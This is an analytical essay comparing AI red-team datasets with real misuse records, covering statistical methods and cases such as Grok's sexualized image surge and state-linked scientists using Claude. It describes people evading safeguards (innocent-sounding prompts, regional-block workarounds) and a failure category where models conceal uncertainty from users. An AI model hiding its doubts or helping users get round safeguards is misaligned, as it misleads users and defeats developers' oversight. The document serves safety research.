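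A list drawn from policies also reflects what companies and governments had thought to forbid by mid-2024, which may not match what people do. Its compilers call it a work in progress, and the policies keep changing. OpenAI had already dropped military uses and warfare from the risks it specified, while Anthropic now has a heading for conventional weapons. Illicit distillation would probably have to go under intellectual property, alongside film piracy. Some entries also have more to do with politics than safety, such as Chinese rules against "subverting state power", which the compilers say amount to censorship. Anyone using the list to compare sources needs to add categories for new kinds of misuse and then relabel the older material.

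Even a perfect codebook gives comparable results only if the graders see comparable evidence. Sheahan and Carroll used the same 19 categories for WildChat and ChatGPT. They then regraded the WildChat replies without showing the grader the model's private reasoning, which had been some of the evidence for those categories. The average error of the predictions rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For "concealed uncertainty", where a model hides its doubts from the user, the error roughly tripled.

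Red-team data and threat-intelligence reports differ far more than that. Someone who reads only a conversation from Anthropic's search-spam case might label it marketing, while someone who also has the investigators' account would label it spam. Developers also publish very few of the conversations behind their cases, so anyone applying a codebook to a threat-intelligence report is mostly labeling an investigator's summary.

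### Clustering the pooled text

A researcher could avoid category lists by combining the text from both sources, converting it into embeddings and clustering them. If red-team attempts and real conversations about the same hazard fell into the same cluster, nobody would have to match categories by hand.

Embeddings also capture style, length and vocabulary. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a political scientist who pools senators' Twitter posts with summaries of congressional bills. K-means puts most of the posts in some clusters and most of the summaries in others, even when both are about immigration. Red-team attempts and real conversations would probably separate in a similar way if pooled, because a crowdworker trying to provoke an assistant writes differently from a scammer who wants a message translated.

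Fan and colleagues treat an embedding as a sum:

embedding = topic + source + everything else

They use an existing method, LEACE, to remove the part that is linearly related to the source. It finds a projection P that minimizes the average of ‖PX − X‖², the squared distance between the new embedding and the original X, subject to

Cov(PX, C) = 0

where C is the source label. In other words, it changes the embeddings as little as possible while leaving no linear correlation with the source. With two sources, this means that both end up with the same average embedding.

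The correction helped with all ten embedding models tested on a mixture of bill summaries and newspaper articles. For MiniLM, a small model, purity (the share of texts that belong to the most common topic in their cluster) rose from 0.346 to 0.507. That is a large improvement, but about half of the texts are still in clusters where another topic is more common.

The correction is riskier when the source and the topic are related, as they are here. Suppose that 90% of red-team attempts are insults and 10% are fraud, while the misuse records have the opposite mix. The difference between the two sources' average embeddings is then

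source difference + 0.8 × (insults − fraud)

because the share of insults differs by 0.8. Making the averages equal removes some of the difference between insults and fraud along with the difference in style. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can distort the content in this way. It also leaves in place any confounder that nobody has labeled, such as the length of a text.

Prompt length may well have affected the results of *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The study pooled prompts from five collections of safety tests and sorted them into six clusters using UMAP and k-means. A language model then named each cluster from four example prompts. One collection, GretelAI, was concentrated in the privacy cluster and another, WildGuardMix, in the self-harm cluster. These two also had by far the longest prompts, with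 medians of over 700 characters, compared with 55 to 136 for the other three. GretelAI was designed with privacy in mind, so its cluster probably reflects its subject, but we can't tell from the clustering alone how much of the separation came from subject and how much from length.

Their score for the quality of the clusters doesn't settle this. The silhouette score of a point is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

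where a is its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The best configuration averaged 0.470 out of a possible 1, so the groups were fairly distinct. The score would be just as high if the algorithm had separated long prompts from short ones. And with only six clusters, a rare hazard has little chance of getting its own. The researchers told the naming model to use "Other" for anything that didn't fit the list of hazards they had given it, but it never did.

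Joint clustering could still help match two sets of conversations, such as the 2022 attempts and WildChat, if someone read samples from each cluster. It doesn't help much with threat-intelligence reports, because an investigator's account of an operation shares hardly any wording with a chat. For those, a hand-made crosswalk is usually the only practical choice, preferably one that records the reason for each match so others can dispute it.

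### Four possible verdicts

A crosswalk that only allows "match" and "no match" would treat very different situations alike. Four verdicts are more informative:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In both | Both sources contain the hazard in a similar form | Hateful text, in the 2022 attempts and in WildChat |
| Same topic, different form | People want different things from the model | Computer crime: crowdworkers asked for explanations, while banned Claude accounts had the model write malware |
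| Absent though it could have appeared | The source had a chance to record the hazard but contains no case | Requests for attack code in the 2022 attempts |
| Impossible to observe | The source would look the same whether or not the hazard occurred | A network of accounts producing search-engine spam, in a dataset of single attempts |

A hazard missing from a source is "absent though it could have appeared" if someone could have tried it there and the record would have shown it. Otherwise, it is "impossible to observe". The label can differ between two records of the same conversations. Fraud is impossible to observe in the Moderation statistics for WildChat, but someone who read the conversations might find many cases.

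"Same topic, different form" requires the most judgment because almost any two conversations differ somehow. A researcher who wanted to show that red teaming is unrealistic could put every hazard in this row. A reasonable test is whether the difference would matter to a developer. A filter that blocks explanations of malware could let through a request to debug it, so the distinction is worth making for computer crime. It matters less which nationality a racist joke is about.

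### What a zero proves

How rare must requests for attack code have been for Ganguli and colleagues to see none among the 2022 attempts?

The reasoning is the same as for rare failures in WildChat. If a share p of all attempts were of this kind, and the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing none in n attempts would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

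because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval: if the true share were any higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no cases. For the 2022 data,

3 / 38,961 = 0.000077, or 0.0077% of attempts

which is about one in 13,000. That looks like strong evidence that almost nobody wanted attack code.

But the attempts were not independent. About 50 of the 324 workers wrote about 80% of them, and a person who didn't think of asking for code in the first conversation may not have thought of it in the six-hundredth. The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for how many equally weighted observations would be as informative as a set of unequally weighted ones:

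n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

Here wᵢ is the share of all attempts that came from worker i, so the shares add up to 1 and the top of the fraction is 1. The effective number is largest if the 50 prolific workers contributed equally and the other 274 did too. Each prolific worker then has a share of 0.8/50, and each of the others has 0.2/274:

Σwᵢ² = 50 × (0.8/50)² + 274 × (0.2/274)² = 0.0128 + 0.00015 = 0.01295

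n_eff = 1 / 0.01295 ≈ 77

For this purpose, the dataset counts as at most about 77 workers. The upper limit becomes 3/77, or about 3.9% of workers, weighted by number of attempts. (The exact formula gives 3.8%.) This is rough because Kish's formula is meant for the precision of averages, not for events that never happened. The calculation also assumes that a worker's further attempts add no information, whereas the 0.0077% figure assumes that every attempt was independent. The correct limit is probably somewhere between the two.

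A zero also depends on how thoroughly somebody looked. Ganguli and colleagues don't say how they searched for code attacks, and reviewers tagged only 1,000 transcripts. If the zero rests on that sample alone, the limit is much higher than 0.0077%, even with independent attempts:

| What counts as an observation | n | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | 38,961 | 0.0077% of attempts |
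| Every attempt in the tagged sample | 1,000 | 0.3% of attempts |
| Every worker, counted equally | 324 | 0.9% of workers |
| Every worker, weighted by attempts | at most 77 | 3.9% of workers |

Counting workers equally gives a lower limit than weighting them does, but it assumes that someone who wrote a few conversations had as much chance to reveal an interest in code as someone who wrote 600. The dataset is public, so searching it for code requests could at least show whether the true count is zero.

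None of these figures accounts for the fact that the instructions did not mention code. At best, the limits apply to other crowdworkers doing the same task. The share could be far higher among people whose instructions mentioned code, and higher still among people who want to break into a computer.

The same formula is useful for chat logs if it is adjusted for missed cases. If a classifier recognizes only a fraction s of the conversations about a hazard, the upper limit is about 3/(s × n). For example, if a classifier recognizes one case in ten and finds none in a million independent conversations, the limit is 0.003%, ten times higher than with a perfect classifier. Threat-intelligence reports have no sensible n because investigators choose which cases to publish, so a hazard's absence from them sets no limit on how common it is.

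### Hazards missing from both sources

Comparing two lists of hazards also raises the question of how many hazards both lists miss. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls this the missing-species problem and warns that "unseen types are easily mistaken for nonexistent types". Biologists often approach it with capture–recapture. They catch, tag and release some animals, and later catch another group. If two thirds of the second group have tags, the first catch probably included about two thirds of the population.

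With n₁ animals in the first catch, n₂ in the second and m in both, the estimated population is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes, people have used the same method to estimate how many faults a large piece of software contains. It could in principle work for hazards. Suppose that red teaming finds 20 hazard categories, misuse records contain 15, and 10 are in both. Then

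N = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two sources contain 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different categories between them, so about five remain undiscovered.

The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent and that every category is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold for AI misuse. If the red team and the investigators both started from the same usage policy, they would look for the same things. The overlap might then be 14 instead of 10:

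N = 20 × 15 / 14 ≈ 21

The search is incomplete because nobody has looked beyond the policy. The lists now contain 21 categories between them, but the real total could be 30 or more.

The estimate will instead be too high if categories found by one source are less likely to appear in the other. A developer that discovers a weakness through red teaming will try to fix it, which may keep that kind of misuse out of its later records. It may also tell its red team not to spend time on misuse that its investigators already understand. If the overlap fell to three, the estimate would be 20 × 15 / 3 = 100, and with no overlap the formula would divide by zero. *Predicting discovery rates of genomic features* (2014) describes the equivalent problem with rabbits, which can become "afraid or fond of the capture device".

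Differences in how easy things are to find also cause trouble, even when neither search influences the other. Suppose there are 30 hazards. Ten are so obvious that both sources always find them, and each source has a one-in-four chance of finding each of the other 20. On average, each list has 10 + 5 = 15 categories, and the overlap is 10 + 20/16 = 11.25. The estimate is

N = 15 × 15 / 11.25 = 20

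which is ten too few. Insults and account-level abuse plausibly differ this much, so the method would tend to underestimate how many subtle hazards are missing.

Unlike rabbits, hazard categories also have boundaries that people choose, and this choice affects the estimate. In the original example with 20 and 15 categories, suppose that one of the ten shared categories is discrimination, and that someone splits it into 20 kinds, as AIR 2024 does with its protected characteristics. If both sources contain all 20, each list and the overlap grow by 19. The estimate becomes 39 × 34 / 29 ≈ 45.7, while the two lists together contain 44 categories. The estimated number of undiscovered hazards drops from five to fewer than two because of the split, without any new hazards being discovered.

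A related method needs only one list. The statistician Anne Chao showed that the number of unseen types is at least about

f₁² / (2 × f₂)

where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If six hazards appear once in a set of independent cases and three appear twice, at least 36/6 = 6 others are probably missing. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses a version of this formula on samples of a language model's output, and cautions that it covers only what the same sampling process has not yet drawn.

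The same limit applies to an estimate of Shakespeare's vocabulary described in *The Statistical Compass*. Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted treated his words as species and estimated that he knew at least 35,000 words that don't appear in his known works. Their estimate covers what else Shakespeare might have written, but not words that only other people knew. Similarly, an estimate based on the 2022 attempts would cover what more crowdworkers might try under the same instructions, but would miss any hazard that only someone running a fake dating service would think of.

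## Hazards seen in real use and missing from red-team clusters

Eight hazards recorded in real use are missing from the 2022 red-team attempts or appear there only in a much simpler form. The table compares each hazard with those attempts and with the AI agent red-teaming contest that the UK's AISI and Gray Swan held in spring 2025.

| Hazard in real use | Verdict for the 2022 attempts | Closest possible verdict for the 2025 contest |
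|---|---|---|
| Code-based crime | Absent though it could have appeared | In both |
| Fraud run as a business | Same topic, different form | Same topic, different form |
| Surveillance systems | Same topic, different form | Same topic, different form |
| Weapons software | Same topic, different form | Same topic, different form |
| Account-level spam and resale of access | Impossible to observe | Impossible to observe |
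| Illicit distillation | Impossible to observe | Impossible to observe |
| Emotional reliance and delusion | Impossible to observe | Impossible to observe |
| Sexual images of real people | Impossible to observe | Impossible to observe |

Contest participants could reveal only hazards on the organizers' fixed list of target behaviors. The last column therefore assumes that one of the targets named the topic, and gives the closest match the format allows. A target calling for malicious code could yield much the same program that a criminal would request. A target calling for a fraudulent payment would cover a single act, whereas a scam center needs help for months. The verdict on images assumes that no target involved editing photographs, since that would have been an unusual task for a contest about agents.

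### What the crowdworkers could have tried

Code-based crime is the clearest oversight. The models that Ganguli and colleagues tested had learned some Python, so a red-team worker could have asked for a malicious program. The risk was already known, since OpenAI had prepared for people to request such programs from Codex.

This verdict covers only writing code. Attacks carried out by AI agents are another part of today's computer crime, and crowdworkers could not have tried them in a chat window in 2022 because the models could only produce text. In a case from Anthropic's 2026 report, extortionists copied over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work.

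Fraud is harder to judge because "fraud and deception" is one of the dataset's labels, so a crosswalk based on labels would show a match. Some attempts under that label may well resemble a single message from a real romance scam, and anyone could check this in the public transcripts. But no attempt could resemble the whole operation, because the scam centers also wanted translations, work schedules and desk assignments. If a crowdworker had asked for a work schedule, the assistant would have written one, and the worker would have had no harmful output to report.

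The attempts to get personal information also resemble surveillance only superficially. The workers wanted the model itself to supply the details, while the consultant in Mali had Claude help build software that collects them from phone networks. Claude didn't need to know anything about anyone to do this, so the conversations could have been almost free of personal data. A filter that looks for addresses, like the one Anthropic used to clean the 2022 dataset, might have found nothing in them.

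The crowdworkers asked how to build bombs, while the group in Yemen had Claude Code write guidance software for rockets and asked why a test had failed. The crowdworkers could have asked for such software in 2022 but overlooked this hazard. It was much less dangerous then, because the models of the time would probably have produced nothing usable.

### Misuse that needs accounts or customers

Search-engine spam and the resale of access could not have appeared in the 2022 data. The crowdworkers used an interface that Anthropic provided, so they had no accounts to duplicate or access to resell. Even a worker who thought of search-engine spam would only have typed a harmless request for keywords.

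OpenAI had already seen spam among users of GPT-3, so the hazard existed in 2022 and didn't depend on more capable models, but this kind of red-team test could not detect it.

Illicit distillation depends on a large volume of exchanges. The largest campaign Anthropic has measured involved over 151 million, about 3,900 times the number of attempts in the 2022 dataset and 84 times the number in the 2025 contest. Distillation also became more attractive as models improved, since a 2022 chat model would have had little reasoning on long tasks to copy.

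### Users in distress

Some users come to harm without trying to get past any safeguard. The 2022 attempts include a topic on suicide, but the workers were following instructions to make an assistant misbehave. A worker playing a deluded user could have tested whether the model went along with the delusion, but not whether a false belief or an attachment grows stronger in someone who talks to the model every day.

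OpenAI can look for such people in its own traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, estimates how often three kinds of warning sign appear:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

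For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

City AM's *ChatGPT* converts the 0.07% into roughly 560,000 people a week, which implies about 800 million users. On that basis, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so the total is less than the roughly 3 million people you get by adding them up. It is at least 1.2 million, which would be the total if one of the larger groups included everyone in the others.

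To get these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem and to good and bad replies, and looked for the signs in real conversations. Outside clinicians reviewed its definitions. OpenAI warns that the numbers may change substantially as its methods improve. Because the signs are rare, it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

False alarms can greatly distort such small percentages. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 users, 100 are in a crisis. A detector finds 80 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, or about 100 people. It has flagged about 180 users, or 0.18%, although the true share is 0.10% and fewer than half of those flagged are in a crisis. OpenAI doesn't give its detector's error rates in its post or say whether the estimates correct for them.

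The estimates could also be too low. They leave out people who hide their distress from the chatbot. In an earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was. If the October estimates relied on similar classifiers, they may have missed some cases for the same reason. The figures are probably best read as rough orders of magnitude.

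The table also suggests how hard emotional reliance is to see in a single message. Among all users, 0.03% of messages show heightened attachment, and 0.15% of users do. Dividing one by the other, the flagged messages of an affected user come to about a fifth of the number of messages that an average user sends:

0.03% / 0.15% = 0.2

So if affected users write at least as much as the average user, at least four fifths of their messages show no sign of the problem. A reviewer who read one of these users' messages at random would probably notice nothing unusual.

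None of these figures measures harm done by ChatGPT. Many people have suicidal thoughts or psychotic episodes without using a chatbot, and OpenAI points out that any very large group of users will include some people who have them. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the chatbot made anyone worse, and its replies may have helped some people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that experts worry about emotional dependency and the reinforcement of harmful thoughts, especially in people with a history of mental health problems. OpenAI's estimates are compatible with those worries but don't show how often either problem occurs.

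### Testing for distress before and after October 2025

OpenAI's standard safety tests for new models already covered suicide and self-harm when the company added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies in October 2025. The tests use sets of difficult conversations rather than people attacking the model, but OpenAI added the new ones after seeing these hazards in real use.

OpenAI tested the updated GPT-5 and the August 2025 version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, and an automated grader judged the replies. Clinicians separately compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o.

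| Area | Acceptable replies, August GPT-5 | Acceptable replies, updated GPT-5 | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The August model did best by far in the area that the standard tests already covered. Testing for a hazard may make a model better at handling it, but the table is weak evidence for this. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so low initial scores were to be expected. The tests in one area may also be harder than those in another.

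The improvement was also much larger in the automated grading than in the clinicians' ratings. For psychosis and mania, unacceptable replies fell by 89% (from 73% to 8%) in the automated grading and by 39% in the clinicians' ratings. The two comparisons used different older models, which could explain part of the gap. OpenAI's use of the same guides to train the model and to track its performance may also have contributed. A model trained on a company's definition of a good reply should score well with a grader that applies that definition, even if a psychiatrist would rate its replies lower.

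The psychiatrists didn't always agree, reaching the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, this corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54, about the same as the agreement on success or failure in the 2022 red-team data. Deciding what counts as a bad reply seems to be difficult even for experts.

ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. In its earlier post, OpenAI said it was also looking for ways to have the model respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then starts another. By October it estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty. This could mean 95% of replies or 95% of conversations. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, a conversation with 50 replies would have a 92% chance of containing at least one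 unsafe reply (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

The clinicians found fewer bad replies in all three areas, so City AM's headline calling the October changes "an illusion of care" seems too harsh. But OpenAI defined the problem, measured it and graded most of the results, and outsiders can't access the conversations.

By June 2026, OpenAI was regularly monitoring these hazards. The 19 categories that Sheahan and Carroll used to compare WildChat with ChatGPT include mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. They measured how often a model fails, so their study doesn't update the October estimates of how many users show signs of distress. WildChat is also poorly suited to studying emotional reliance, because most conversations in the sample are short and unlikely to produce an unhealthy attachment.

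### Grok and sexualized images of real people

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it through its own app and website or on the social network X, which belongs to the same group. On X, users could ask the @Grok account to alter a photo in a public thread, and Grok posted the result there. Outsiders could therefore count the misuse, which is rarely possible with a chatbot.

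Grok could edit photos months before the mass misuse. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the @Grok account began generating images in March 2025 and editing them about a month later. In July, xAI introduced a model that better preserved a person's face. On December 23 and 24, it added a button for editing images on X, including those posted by other users.

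On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that @Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. Publicity may have mattered more than the new button, which probably explains only part of the increase because it sent people to Grok's website, while the count covers posts by the @Grok account.

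Three groups estimated what share of the images was sexual. Conger and colleagues had one AI model find images of women and another judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, found 12,995 sexualized images in a random sample of 20,000, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. AI Forensics, another nonprofit, collected images from posts that mentioned Grok, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

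| Count | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, January 1–7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000, December 29 – January 8 | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65% |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000, December 25 – January 1 | People in "minimal attire" | 53% |

Conger and colleagues put the total at 1.8 million or more, and CCDH put it at about 3 million. Their definitions matter much more to this difference than sampling error does. CCDH included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, while the newspaper tried to be conservative. With 20,000 randomly chosen images, the margin of error on a share of 65% is less than one percentage point, which is too small to explain the difference.

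Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over its earlier research on hate speech on X (a court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026), so the separate newspaper count is useful. Both sources support the claim that Grok produced millions of sexualized images.

The number of images of children is less certain. CCDH identified 101 in its sample and scaled this up to 23,338. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the result as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is stronger than the data allow because the estimate is a midpoint rather than a minimum. CCDH also judged ages by appearance, and its definition of a sexualized image is not a legal test. AI Forensics found that 2% of its images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but this figure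 includes images that weren't sexual.

These counts do not give the number of victims. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH did not look at the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some users may have altered pictures of themselves, and other people may appear in hundreds of images. The counts also leave out anything people made privately in Grok's app or on its website. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it could not reliably estimate how many harmful deepfakes its standalone service had produced.

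The count from user reports is far smaller. By March 6, 2026, X had removed 126 posts with child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada. Canada accounts for a small part of X's use, so the 126 posts are not directly comparable with the 3 million figure. Still, a company that relied on such reports would have had little idea of the scale.

### What regulators found

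In findings published in June 2026, the Canadian commissioner concluded that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law because they had not obtained valid consent to use people's personal information for sexualized deepfakes, and that a reasonable person would consider the practice inappropriate. He took no position on the number of images. The companies had since added safeguards but had not shown that these worked well enough, so he classed the complaint as well-founded and unresolved. In a news release, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) added that xAI had launched the image tool without proper safeguards or enough thought about possible harm to privacy.

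The companies disagreed, arguing that users bear the main responsibility for what they generate and that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards with innocent-sounding words. Some users did this, but many simply asked Grok to remove a woman's clothes. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*, Reuters found in February that Grok still made sexualized images when users said outright that the people in them had not consented. A tester could have discovered this without special skill.

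The January restrictions had an effect on X. X first limited image generation to paying users and later said it had stopped @Grok from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. By January 13–14, the share of AI Forensics' sampled images that showed people in minimal attire had fallen from over half to about 10%. But when Conger and colleagues published their investigation on January 22, Grok's app and website still allowed users to make sexual content in private.

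Other proceedings are still open. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) began investigating X on January 12. By October it had gathered its evidence, including on how X had assessed the risk of illegal content, but had not decided whether X had broken the law. The European Commission is also investigating.

AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November. The states allege that xAI promoted a "spicy mode" that could turn a photo of a real person into a nude image. Virginia says the company left out protections that other developers had adopted. The company says it acted promptly once it learned of the misuse.

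The 2022 crowdworkers could not have elicited images like these, because the models they attacked generated only text. But the experts who red-teamed DALL·E 2 had already reported related dangers, and sexual deepfakes later became common elsewhere. One forum hosted 43,000 such videos at its peak in 2023. The hazard was well known by the time @Grok could edit photos in spring 2025, and xAI had about eight months to test for it before the surge. If the states' allegations are true, the company was selling the ability to make these images, and more red teaming would probably have made little difference.

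## Hazards common in red teaming and rare in observed misuse

Red-team data contain many attempts at harms that seldom appear in records of misuse. Race was the largest topic in the 2022 attempts, but hateful speech is not among the seven areas of misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report, and neither is animal abuse. The report lists five cases of biological misuse, but the users were scientists, and nobody outside their programs knows whether any of the work was meant for a weapon.

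### Insults and hateful statements

Researchers can identify hateful speech in public chat logs because OpenAI's Moderation tool has a category for it. Comparing hateful content with another kind of harmful content in the same source, rather than with all messages, keeps innocent messages from distorting the comparison. Sexual content is convenient for this because all three sources have plenty of it.

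| Source | Content about or against groups | Sexual content | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 attempts | 5,778 attempts in seven topics | 2,877 attempts | 2 to 1 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 0.36% of conversations | 3.40% | 1 to 9 |
| WildChat | 0.14% of messages | 5.93% | 1 to 42 |

The red-team workers tried to get remarks about groups of people twice as often as they tried to get sexual content, while in both logs sexual content was far more common than hate. The categories don't match perfectly. An attempt in a topic about religion may contain nothing hateful, and the Moderation tool probably misses hateful requests in polite language. Some insults may also fall under harassment instead of hate. If harassment is counted with hate, the ratio of the two combined to sexual content is about 1 to 1.4 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1 to 7 in WildChat, so sexual content is still more common.

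Part of the gap may reflect unusual demand for erotica on free websites that required no registration. Hateful requests were not that rare in absolute terms. The 0.36% in LMSYS-Chat-1M is about 3,600 conversations, roughly as many as the 3,484 red-team attempts about race, although some LMSYS-Chat-1M users were also testing the models.

Threat-intelligence reports can't show how often people ask for hateful or abusive text. Someone who wants a racist joke for his own amusement needs only one account and one message, so investigators have no network to uncover. Such text appears in the reports when it is part of something larger, as when a Chinese network asked ChatGPT for insults to post at the dissident Li Ying. A crowdworker red teaming a model in 2022 needed only an offensive reply, not one that would hurt a particular person.

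Bias can also do harm when nobody is misusing the model. If a chatbot gives worse career advice to people with foreign names, the users have done nothing wrong, so a team that looks for wrongdoers won't find a case. The lack of such cases in misuse records is no reason to stop testing for them. The DEF CON task on inconsistent treatment of majority and minority groups was closer to this problem than most of the 2022 attempts.

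### Animal abuse and invented addresses

Animal abuse was a small topic even in the 2022 attempts, and some of the conversations under that label were apparently about training dogs. The usual records of real use barely cover it. The Moderation categories don't include cruelty to animals, though the tool might flag a graphic description as violence, and a threat-intelligence team would have little interest in a single cruel owner. The frequency of such requests in real use is best described as unmeasured until someone searches for them in WildChat, whose text is public.

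In the attempts to get personal information, the model often made up the addresses. A stalker who received an invented address would soon find it useless and might never ask again. A misuse record would then contain little beyond the request itself.

A similar request can be more dangerous today, because many chatbots can search the web and may find the real address. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025), Wang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, argue more generally that a safe model can become dangerous when a developer connects it to tools. On their view, a tester who makes the same request now is testing a product, rather than a model as in 2022.

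### Five cases of biological research

Developers test heavily for help with biological weapons because they fear the harm a single success could do. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the abilities that make AI useful to biologists could also help malicious actors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

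The evidence for that fear comes mostly from controlled studies and benchmarks. These suggest that AI can help substantially more than the internet alone, but according to the report, larger studies are needed to confirm this. Studies of actual weapons development are rare and expensive, and law and ethics limit what researchers can try. Cases from real use could therefore provide evidence that tests can't.

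The people in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists who got around the company's block on access from their countries. Three cases involved viruses and two involved toxins. Four had some connection to a state program or institution, including one project planned for a military research institute. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it adds that researchers may not know the purpose of their own work, as was true of many in the Soviet Union's biological weapons program.

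Anthropic found the cases in several ways. In one case, a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The subject and the institution involved led investigators to look further, and they discovered a platform through which dozens of life scientists could reach AI models. Another case came from an account that a reseller was sharing among more than a dozen customers. Anthropic banned two more accounts for evading the regional block, and the scientists' own descriptions of their work helped reveal its connection with state programs.

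Anthropic's conclusions about capability differ from case to case. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the classifiers had confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic thinks they gave mainly clerical help with analyzing data and planning studies. In another case, Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. This saves a scientist time, but it doesn't show that the model can do anything in biology that the scientist could not.

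Anthropic says that its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help an expert with dangerous research, but that it is no longer confident this is true of its current models. It sees the five cases as evidence that state-connected scientists are evading Anthropic's controls to use Claude for research with both peaceful and harmful applications. It does not see them as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

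### Did the cases vindicate earlier testing?

Outside experts disagree about how worrying the research was. Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* reports that Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told *Science* that many, if not all, of the experiments were basic biology. Wain-Hobson quotes two others in *Anthropic Park 2*. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist, had seen no example that would have been impossible without AI, though he thinks AI puts such methods within reach of more people. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefense, said nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was related to a weapons program. He would want to know about the researchers' publications, institutions and funding to judge that.

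Wain-Hobson, who writes about risky virus research, objects that conscientious scientists doing basic research would not hide their identities. But Anthropic doesn't serve these scientists' countries, which weakens this evidence, since even a botanist there would have to use the same disguises to get help with a paper on mosses. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. One researcher told Claude to keep the identity of certain toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports, which is more suspicious, but even that could have an innocent explanation, such as commercial secrecy.

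The cases support the earlier decision to test for biological misuse, because people do bring sensitive biology to these models, and the classifiers blocked or diverted some of it. They fit less well with the kind of attacker developers had mostly imagined. Anthropic's earlier safeguards mainly targeted novices who wanted to recreate known weapons, but none of the five users was a novice. In three cases, the classifiers let most or all of the work through because it fell outside what they were designed to stop. A red-team request for a weapon and a virologist's grant application belong in the row "same topic, different form".

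Anthropic's five cases don't show that the fear of novices was mistaken, because they were published as illustrations, not as a representative sample. A novice who openly asked for a weapon and was refused would have given the company little to write about. The company also regards open malice as a sign of an unsophisticated user, since more capable people can present their requests as ordinary science. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unresolved whether AI mainly helps experts or novices, and five cases involving scientists are too few to settle the question.

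### Four explanations for rarity

A hazard can be rare in a developer's records because of low demand, refusals, use of other models or failures of detection. The number of recorded cases can be written as

recorded cases = N × a × b × c

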